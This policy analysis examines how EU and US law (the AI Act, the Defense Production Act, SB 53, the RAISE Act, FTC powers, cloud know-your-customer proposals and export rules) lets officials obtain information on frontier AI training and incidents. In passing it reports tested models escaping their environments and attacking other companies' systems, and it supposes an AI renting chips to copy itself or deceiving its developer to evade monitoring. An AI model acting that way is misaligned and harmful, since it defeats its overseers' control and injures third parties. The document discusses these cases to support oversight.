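All these powers apply only to models that the Act covers. OpenAI's technical report on the summer 2026 attack on Hugging Face found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). If the Act doesn't apply to such a model, the AI Office has no right to its documentation or test results, and OpenAI had no duty under the Act to report what the model did. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

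The best argument against coverage comes from the Act's definitions. A company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by developing it and placing it on the market. The Act's term "putting into service" includes a company's own use, but in the definition of a provider it applies to AI systems, not models. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before that point. A research model that nobody sells would seem to fall outside the Act on each of these grounds.

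Supporters of coverage can point to recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. It exempts a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. This exemption would be unnecessary if the Act didn't cover internal models anyway. Its conditions are also narrow. A developer might use an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial chatbot, which is arguably essential to a product, and a model that breaks into another company's servers can easily affect people's rights.

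In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) finds four ways that internal deployment could fall under Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope. Besides sales in Europe, that article covers companies in Europe that use AI systems, and systems elsewhere whose output people use in the EU. Pistillo also considers two provisions that weigh against coverage, the exclusion in Article 2(8) and another in Article 2(6) for models that serve only scientific research and development. He treats the second as particularly complex.

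The Commission's position partly supports the case for coverage. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle, and with it the provider's duties, begins with the large pre-training run. In October, Virkkunen defended the Act on the ground that its rules cover the whole lifecycle. This reasoning works well for a model on its way to market, because the company will become its provider and can expect to account for the earlier stages, but less well for a model that the company never intends to sell.

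Going by its wording alone, the Act probably doesn't cover a model built purely for research. A recital can guide how a law is read but can't create a duty that the articles leave out. The exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't apply when a company tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which doesn't describe an escape well. The argument that the Act applies is much stronger when the unreleased model helps to build or run a commercial product, as many internal models at large developers probably do. The EU's courts would make the final decision.

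*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. A developer could accept such an evaluation for its next product but refuse one for a research model. The AI Office could then learn something about the research model by asking about the company's released models and the security arrangements they share with it.

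### Cloud platforms and chip suppliers

Article 91 lets the Commission question only the provider of the model concerned or its representative, and Article 92 has the same limit. Neither article allows the AI Office to ask a cloud platform how many chips a customer rented, or a chip designer who its buyers are.

Several of these companies do develop models, which makes them providers if they put those models on the EU market. The Commission could therefore ask Google how much compute it used to train Gemini. It couldn't use the same power to ask Google what compute Anthropic rents from it, because the answer would have no bearing on whether Google's own models comply. A request to Nvidia could likewise cover the training of its Nemotron models but not its chip sales.

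The AI Office can obtain some of the platforms' records through the developer. It can ask the developer for its cloud bills, and when it evaluates a model it can demand access to the infrastructure that hosts it, which the developer would have to arrange with the platform. But records obtained this way aren't an independent check on the developer. A developer that rents from three platforms could hand over the bills from only two, and those bills wouldn't show that a third set was missing.

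The Act also gives the AI Office separate powers over AI systems under its own supervision, such as a chatbot from the company that built the underlying model. The Office can inspect the provider's premises and interview people under investigation, according to Mondaq. These powers still don't oblige cloud platforms to report on their customers.

A platform could still volunteer what it knows. But under the implementing regulation, anyone who gives the Commission documents for a case agrees that the accused company may get access to them, subject to the rules on secrecy. The accused developer's outside lawyers could read what the platform said about their client. A cloud company that earns much of its revenue from a few large developers has little reason to take that risk unless the law requires it to.

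## The view that developers should report: United States federal and state law

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's, so a federal official who wants a developer's records has to rely on a law that Congress passed for another purpose. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War, came closest to producing regular reports. It covers cloud platforms and chip companies as well as developers, unlike the EU's powers over general-purpose models. California and New York have since passed AI laws, but these require information about accidents and dangerous capabilities, not computing power.

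*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could report to a government. The list covers current and upcoming training runs, with their compute and data; the fields in which each model is used, with usage statistics; and incidents, including "near misses" that hurt nobody. Commercially sensitive details of development and deployment would go only to government. Reports on risks and incidents would also go to independent experts and to other developers that report. No American law now in force requires all of this.

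### What the Defense Production Act allows

Section 705 of the Act, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the President obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or other means. He may require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. An earlier executive order passed this power to the Commerce Department, which gave it to BIS. BIS could therefore ask a developer how much compute it used, ask the cloud platform how much it supplied, and compare the answers.

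The Act restricts why officials may ask such questions more than whom they may ask. The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act, which concerns American industry's ability to supply the national defence. In 2003 Congress added that the permitted purposes include studies of that ability. Officials must also define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand, and make sure that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. A developer that had given the same facts to CAISI, or perhaps to a state, could cite that last condition to avoid supplying them again.

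A person who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a frontier training run, but the threat of prison may make its executives more likely to comply. The government can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

In return for reporting, companies get fairly strong confidentiality protections. If a company requests confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose what it sent unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer.

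### Executive Order 14110 and the quarterly reports

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to use the Act to collect information about AI. A BIS notice in the Federal Register (2024) describes the requirements. Companies building "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to build them, had to report their training activities and plans, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. These were models with a wide range of uses that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Developers also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

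The separate duty to report large computing clusters applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one, including cloud platforms and other owners that did not train models themselves.

As Kolt and colleagues explain, the first duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly genetic sequences. The order initially set the threshold for clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second in one data centre. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples is exactly at that threshold. A developer with 60,000 of the same chips would fall below it but could still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 48 days. It would have to report the run but not the cluster, so officials needed both duties to see who was training a frontier model and who else had the computing power to do so.

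Commerce started with a mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported the start of the scheme in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, noted that Commerce had so far issued no public rule or notice on the reports.

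BIS proposed such a rule in September 2024. Developers and cluster owners would report every quarter on that quarter's activities and their plans for the following six months. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) described the reporting as mandatory for both AI developers and computing providers. Companies would also have to answer follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A company that no longer met the criteria would keep filing for nearly two years, until it had sent seven quarterly reports in a row confirming that nothing had changed.

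The six-month forecast would have solved much of the timing problem in quarterly reporting, because even a 29-day run should have appeared in the last filing before it started. But if a company decided on a run after filing, officials might not have learned of it until it was over.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, to the proposal's use of computing thresholds to decide who must report.

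BIS had not made the proposal a binding rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the information but left in place section 705, BIS's authority to use it, and BIS's older regulations for surveying industry. The government also kept whatever companies had already sent, but the only collection BIS described in its proposal was the January 2024 survey, and a list of training runs planned at that time contains very little information about the models of late 2026.

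Trump has since chosen a voluntary arrangement. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), his Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 lets developers give agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before wider release. Classified tests of cyber capability determine which models qualify. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, so developers can decline. Officials who get early access to a finished model still don't learn what is in training or where the clusters are.

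### Can a wartime supply law support permanent reporting?

BIS based its legal case on the needs of the defence industry. It argued that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need frontier models to stay competitive. The government therefore needs to know how many American companies can build such models, and whether the models are reliable enough for military use and secure against attack. It also needs to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons. Because the industry changes quickly, BIS concluded that it needed an "ongoing assessment".

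Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups questioned whether this was lawful. Two objections were that the Act exists to promote production, not to restrict it, and that AI isn't a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI considers both objections legally dubious. The text of section 705 supports that assessment, because it doesn't require an emergency and a duty to report doesn't stop a company from producing anything.

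It is harder to defend making the scheme permanent. BIS has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, and according to the Institute it last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark has no legal force, and Congress's 2003 amendment weighs against it. But the amendment refers to "industry studies", which are normally temporary.

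On balance, the wording favours the government. Besides studies, section 705 lets the President require "reports and the keeping of such records", and neither phrase is limited to a single occasion. A duty to report clusters and planned training runs fits the Act well because both measure industrial capacity. Using the Act to require reports on harm to consumers, or on how a company divides its compute between customers and its own research, would be harder to justify unless officials could show a link to defence. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have relied on an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". A court that shared this concern might read the Act more narrowly. The Institute knew of no lawsuit when it wrote its memorandum, and the revocation ended the scheme that a company might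 have challenged.

A developer might also worry about what officials would do with its answers. Other parts of the Act let the President make companies prioritise government contracts. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Act to use Anthropic's models more widely without the company's consent, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the AP that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. BIS had said in 2024 that its reports would help ensure that models were available to the defence industry. The Pentagon's threat gives developers more reason to answer such questions as narrowly as they can.

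The Act also keeps expiring. Most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress restored them in November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The February update of that briefing, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), gives the next deadline as 30 September. A stopgap budget bill then moved the deadline to 11 December, according to the text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). An earlier lapse lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

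A lapse of the Act might not end the power to ask questions. Under section 705, that power lasts while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards, but the Congressional Research Service doesn't list section 705 among the provisions exempt from expiry. The government could argue that the two extra years would mean nothing if the section expired with the rest. A company could reply that officials can't need information to administer an Act whose main powers have ended. This dispute could delay a quarterly report for months.

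The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but the Senate still had no matching bill in August. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed another short extension among the likely outcomes for the measures expiring on 11 December.

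### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

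All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the developer notifies the Office in writing of another "reasonable schedule". SB 53 thus leaves developers some control over the timing of their reports as well as over the content, about which Charnock and colleagues complained.

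New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version borrows heavily from SB 53, including the 10²⁶ threshold and the $500 million revenue cutoff for most duties. It adds a requirement to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours.

| Rule | Who is covered | What must be sent | To whom | By when | Maximum penalty |
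|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal of 2024 (never in force) | Developers of models and owners of clusters above set thresholds | Training activity and plans, clusters, security, test results | BIS | Every quarter | $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| SB 53, incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Date, plain description, why the incident qualifies, whether internal use was involved | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
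| SB 53, internal use | The same, with revenue above $500 million | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | California Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Chiefly developers above the same two lines | Registration; incident reports | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

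SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law uses that term only for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Most of the near misses that Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report would fall outside this definition.

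The definition can miss attacks like those that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out during testing. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed well below $1 billion, only the category for deception could apply. A developer could argue that its model had attacked a third party and not deceived the developer. An official could answer that a model that escapes a test environment has bypassed its developer's controls, and that the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. The developer makes the first decision, and fifteen days is a short time to settle that argument.

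Neither state asks for the facts about compute that BIS wanted. A company has to know whether its training run has passed 10²⁶ FLOP to determine whether SB 53 applies, but it doesn't have to tell California when the run began, how large it was or where the chips are. New York's register should at least give officials a list of the companies that consider themselves covered. The list will help them decide which companies to supervise, but not when to test those companies' models.

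The agencies that receive these reports may also struggle to use them. Kolt and colleagues say that such agencies need technical expertise, secure systems, legal authority and independence. California chose the agency that coordinates its response to earthquakes and wildfires, and New York chose its financial regulator. Both are used to handling urgent or confidential reports, but neither began with a staff of AI specialists. SB 53 partly makes up for this by letting the Office pass incident reports to the federal government, where CAISI could examine them.

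The public can't yet see how many reports California has received. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public-records law and requires the Office to publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, starting on 1 January 2027. A low number in the first summary could mean either that little went wrong or that most of what went wrong didn't meet the law's definition of an incident.

The fines are small compared with Europe's. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, while the EU can fine it 3 per cent. California's fines also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that has trained a frontier model must report incidents but faces no such fine if it doesn't. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits, according to Mondaq. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*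 (2026) describes bills now before Congress that would add federal incident reporting.

### Investigations by the FTC, the states and Congress

Officials who can't wait for a report can open an investigation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection and competition law, can compel answers in two main ways. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file special reports about their business and practices, even when it suspects no wrongdoing. If it suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena.

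The FTC could use a 6(b) order to question most of the companies in the supply chain about compute contracts, internal use or security, but a public report takes a long time. In January 2024 it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and gave them 45 days to respond. Its staff published their report in January 2025.

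On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC looks at whether a company has treated consumers or competitors unlawfully. It could, for example, compare a developer's public safety claims with its internal test results, and a false claim could be grounds for a case. But the FTC must by law keep confidential the documents that companies hand over, and it shares them with other agencies mainly for law enforcement, so CAISI, which has no enforcement role, can't count on seeing them.

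State attorneys general can usually demand documents when they suspect that a company has deceived consumers in their state. California's attorney general can also sue a large developer that fails to send a report under SB 53 or makes a false statement in one. Several states can act together, which makes it harder for a company to refuse their demands but tends to slow the case. Attorneys general may become more willing to bring such cases. Democrats gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

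Congress can ask the widest range of questions. A committee needs a legislative purpose, but with several AI bills pending, it can easily show one for almost any fact about compute, deployment or incidents. It can question executives under oath and demand records from government agencies as well as companies. Democrats, who won both houses in November and take control in January, have indicated that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Lau and colleagues also report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a single select panel on AI because it would intrude on their jurisdiction. Without one, companies could face overlapping questions from several committees.

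Congress has already made some compute figures public. On 19 November, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released Commerce Department export licensing records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. An oversight body would want this level of detail, with named buyers and quantities. But the figures ran only to 11 May, so they were six months old when published. They also covered approvals rather than deliveries, and none of the chips had shipped by May.

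A company that resists a congressional subpoena can delay much longer than that. The full House or Senate normally has to vote to hold it in contempt or to go to court, and a criminal case depends on the Justice Department, which will remain under a Republican president. Most companies negotiate instead and hand over part of what the committee wanted. This process can work well for finding out why an incident happened, but it is too slow for learning about a 29-day training run before it ends.

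## The view that cloud platforms should identify customers and report large users

A developer that rents its chips can't hide a large training run from the cloud platform, because it has to reserve the machines in advance and the platform counts the hours they run for billing. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires platforms to routinely share these records with an AI oversight body. Supporters of the cloud approach want platforms to identify their largest customers, record what those customers use, and report some of them to the government.

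### A duty borrowed from banks

"Know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the account for. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI chips. At the time, American platforms didn't have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy those chips could rent them instead, and no official tracked the rentals.

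The scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computation, which the government would revise as training methods improved. Above it, platforms would gather information on their customers, look for fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matched the government's high-risk profiles. They would also have to refuse customers the government named. The Commerce Department would design the rules with the industry and enforce them.

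In July 2023 a member of Congress had proposed a ban on renting controlled chips to users in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they expected American platforms to lose business while China built up its own supply or rented elsewhere. They also thought renting gave more control than selling. A seller can't take back an exported chip, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A rented chip stays with the platform, which sees how much each customer uses and can cut off access at any time. Egan and Heim would therefore have restricted only large amounts of compute, and only for companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.

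They add in a footnote that a customer might one day be an AI system trying to rent chips to copy itself, and that platforms should make sure every account is tied to a legal entity. Such a customer has been easier to imagine since the summer of 2026, when models being tested attacked other companies' systems.

Heim and colleagues widened the proposal in 2024 by giving platforms four roles. As securers, they would protect weights and data centres against theft and attack. As record keepers, they would store basic facts about who used how much computing power, which investigators could consult after an incident. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of their claims, such as that a training run had stayed below a reporting threshold. As enforcers, they would withhold chips from a developer that lacked a required licence, or shut down a model that was spreading out of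 control.

Some of these roles require much more of a private company than others. Platforms already do most of the first two for their own reasons. Enforcement is harder to delegate, because many platforms sell models that compete with their customers' models, and a platform that wrongly cuts off a rival gains from the mistake. A law would need to specify exactly when a platform must refuse service and leave it little discretion.

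The proposal covers customers who control what the chips do, but not people who only use a finished model over the internet. Officials would therefore learn a lot about who is training models but very little about who is using them.

### The five steps, and where the comparison with banks fails

Suppose a company registered in Ireland six months ago asks a cloud platform for 20,000 chips for five months. A bank opening an account for such a company would first identify it from its registration documents and address. The bank would then look for the people behind it. American rules have generally required banks to look for anyone who owns a quarter or more of a company, even through a chain of other companies. Cloud platforms could follow both steps with little change.

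Next, the bank assesses the risk by considering the customer's country, line of business and source of money, and asks more questions where the answers look odd. The platform could ask who is paying, what the chips are for, and whether the company employs anyone who has trained a large model. The bank then monitors the account and compares what the customer does with what it said it would do. If something looks wrong, the bank reports it to the authorities without telling the customer.

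The comparison with banks starts to fail at monitoring and reporting. Banks have learned from decades of criminal cases that cash deposits just under a reporting limit are suspicious. Nobody has a comparable list of warning signs for AI training. A company that wants 20,000 chips for five months is behaving as a legitimate developer would, and training a model to help with cyberattacks can use the same chips in the same way as training one to write software. For computing power, the suspicious facts are mostly about the customer, such as a refusal to name an owner.

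A bank transfer also usually involves a second bank that might notice a problem, whereas a cloud platform rents chips directly to the customer and no other platform sees the job. A bank can freeze money that is still in the account, but a platform that discovers a problem after a training run can't recover weights the customer has already copied elsewhere, so the checks have to come before the run, or at least during it.

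Monitoring large cloud customers is in one respect easier than monitoring bank customers. American banks file millions of suspicious activity reports each year, more than officials can read closely. Heim and colleagues have in mind customers whose computing jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and there are few enough of them for a platform to investigate each one by hand.

### What 70 million chip-hours look like on a bill

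Egan and Heim chose total operations for their threshold because platforms already bill by the chip-hour (one chip running for one hour), and chip-hours can be converted into operations. The H100, an Nvidia AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that, it does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 70 million chip-hours, or about 145 days on the Irish company's 20,000 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

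The reservation is the earliest sign. The platform can tell that a run of roughly this size is possible when a customer orders 20,000 chips on one site, joined by a fast network, for five months without a break. The running total of operations is a much later sign, since this customer would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on about day 15 and wouldn't reach 10²⁶ until the day it finished. If officials want time to prepare tests, the duty to report has to depend on how much compute a customer has reserved rather than used.

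The bill gives an upper limit on the size of the run. At full speed, 70 million chip-hours would yield about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 30 per cent utilisation the total would be about 7.5 × 10²⁵, below the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws, while at 50 per cent it would be about 1.3 × 10²⁶, above the threshold. The H100 can also perform about twice as many operations a second on less precise numbers, and the bill doesn't show which precision the customer used. To narrow the range, the platform would need to check its readings of how busy the chips were.

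Flat-rate contracts make it even harder to tell how much computing a customer has used. A customer that reserves 20,000 chips for a year pays for 175 million chip-hours whether it trains for 145 days or 300. A customer that split the 145-day run equally between three platforms would use about 23 million chip-hours on each, or 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the threshold. Egan and Heim wanted platforms to work together against this kind of evasion, and asked the government to publish guidance on what competing platforms may tell one another without breaking antitrust law.

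### Telling training from inference

A chip-hour costs the same whether the customer uses it to train a model or to serve one to the public, so an official who sees only the bill can't tell the two uses apart. Heim and colleagues think the platform probably could, by combining the bill with basic data on how the hardware is used.

Training a model and serving it to users put different loads on a data centre. In ordinary training, each chip processes its share of the data, and then all the chips exchange results before any can begin the next step. Power use and internal traffic rise and fall together across the whole cluster, day and night, for weeks. From time to time the cluster saves a full copy of the weights to storage in case something fails. Very little data leaves the building. When a company serves a chatbot, by contrast, small groups of chips work independently, demand drops when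 customers sleep, and answers are sent out over the internet continuously.

These signs should separate a classic training run from a busy chatbot fairly well, but they work less well on jobs in between. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task, software grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the good ones. Writing the attempts is inference, but it is part of a training run and can use much of the run's computing power. A developer may also run one model around the clock to write training material for another. On the platform's meters, both jobs can look like inference with no customers.

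A customer could also disguise its work, for instance by adding pauses or needless traffic. Heim and colleagues list resistance to such tricks as an unsolved problem. A classifier of this kind is good enough to help officials choose which customers to question, but it would be a weak basis for a fine.

Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will help verify details that a platform can't check from outside a job, such as whether the developer ran a particular safety test. This is hardware that seals off a job so that even the platform can't look inside, and can issue a signed statement of which program ran. A developer could then prove that it had run the test while keeping the model private. Heim and colleagues say this still needs research and development.

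### Customer checks before November 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made part of this mandatory. It would have required American cloud platforms, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer and record its name, address, means of payment, contact details and network addresses. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Platforms would have had to ask all their customers to find out which were foreign.

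Heim and colleagues saw the plan as a start and wanted it to also cover American customers who use compute at frontier scale, because a dangerous model can be developed in the United States too. In January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction to collect reports on training. Commerce could still impose the identity checks, because they rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. The proposal doesn't appear to have become binding since.

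Customer checks entered American law through export controls instead. In its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies to treat renting out computing services to help train an advanced model for certain foreign-owned customers as a warning sign. Four months later, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made some chip exports to China conditional on the buyer having know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use.

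Neither measure did much about Chinese companies renting chips in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips after Washington tightened limits on sales to China. Companies built data centres there and rented out the computing power to Chinese customers, an arrangement that appeared to be legal.

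### The rule of November 2026

BIS responded on 19 November 2026 with an "interim final rule" that took effect that day, while the public could still comment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted it. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS justified the rule by citing the danger that hostile states would use advanced computing to develop weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure or upset the military balance.

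A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips, or pass them on abroad, if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

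Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 16,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so 12 million corresponds to 750 H100s, the same figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. With a chip twice as fast, 375 would be enough.

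This is a small cluster for frontier training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the trigger notably low and points out that the Diffusion Rule let a company export more than twice that amount as a small order, without a licence. That allowance was 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the old one limited what a buyer could receive in a year and the new one limits what restricted customers can use at one time.

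BIS's new trigger also differs from the threshold that Egan and Heim proposed because it counts capacity rather than total operations, which depend on how long the chips run. A Chinese company renting 100,000 H100s for a single day would be far above the trigger, although it could perform only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A Chinese company renting 700 of them for two years would stay below the trigger but could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

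BIS tried to prevent customers from escaping the rule by spreading their work over several sites. It counts capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data. This should catch a platform that offers 400 chips in each of two connected buildings, but it would apparently miss a customer that rented 700 chips from each of three unconnected companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add up the capacity it provides to separate restricted customers. Two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 chips each would exceed the trigger only if their capacity were combined. Katten advises operators to track compute for each group of related customers.

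### Customers' customers and the price of silence

The rule also applies when a restricted company is the customer's customer. Suppose a French software company rents chips in Norway. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the Norwegian data centre may need a licence if it knows that the French company is training a model for a company in Beijing, helping to train one, or just supplying it with models. The last case could be very broad. If the French company runs one model for thousands of businesses and only one of them is Chinese-owned, it is hard to say how much of the capacity should count.

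Under American export rules, a company "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that the thing is true, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. The November rule goes further by requiring a supplier, before it ships chips to a foreign data centre, to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including how it traces owners in restricted countries. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

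This presumption gives data centres a strong reason to check their customers. An operator in Norway may have no direct dealings with BIS and little fear of an American fine, but it needs chips, and it may not get any if it can't tell its supplier who its customers are. When the supplier ships without a licence, it has to tell recipients about the licensing duty, so an operator can't easily claim later that it didn't know about the rule.

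The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre that used to serve local banks starts renting more than 12 million aggregate TPP to a restricted company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission, even if the chips don't move or change owner. Data centres that already served such customers on this scale must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, and applying by then isn't enough. The text applies this deadline to anyone providing a "significant volume of compute power" but doesn't define the phrase. WilmerHale assumes BIS means the same 12 million.

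The one exception is for systems that only rank or suggest products and content, like those of online shops and social media. The supplier has to give BIS details of each such arrangement. Katten warns that the exception seems to conflict with the rule's introduction, under which operators serving these systems will also need a licence after 90 days.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them, because BIS sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, which the other law firms leave out. In the five countries, recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, as long as the supplier reports to BIS every month.

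### Is renting out a chip an export?

For 17 years BIS had said that giving customers remote access to chips through the cloud was not an export. It first took this position in an opinion of January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that a cloud company "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", since the chip stays where it is and only the results of the calculation cross the border.

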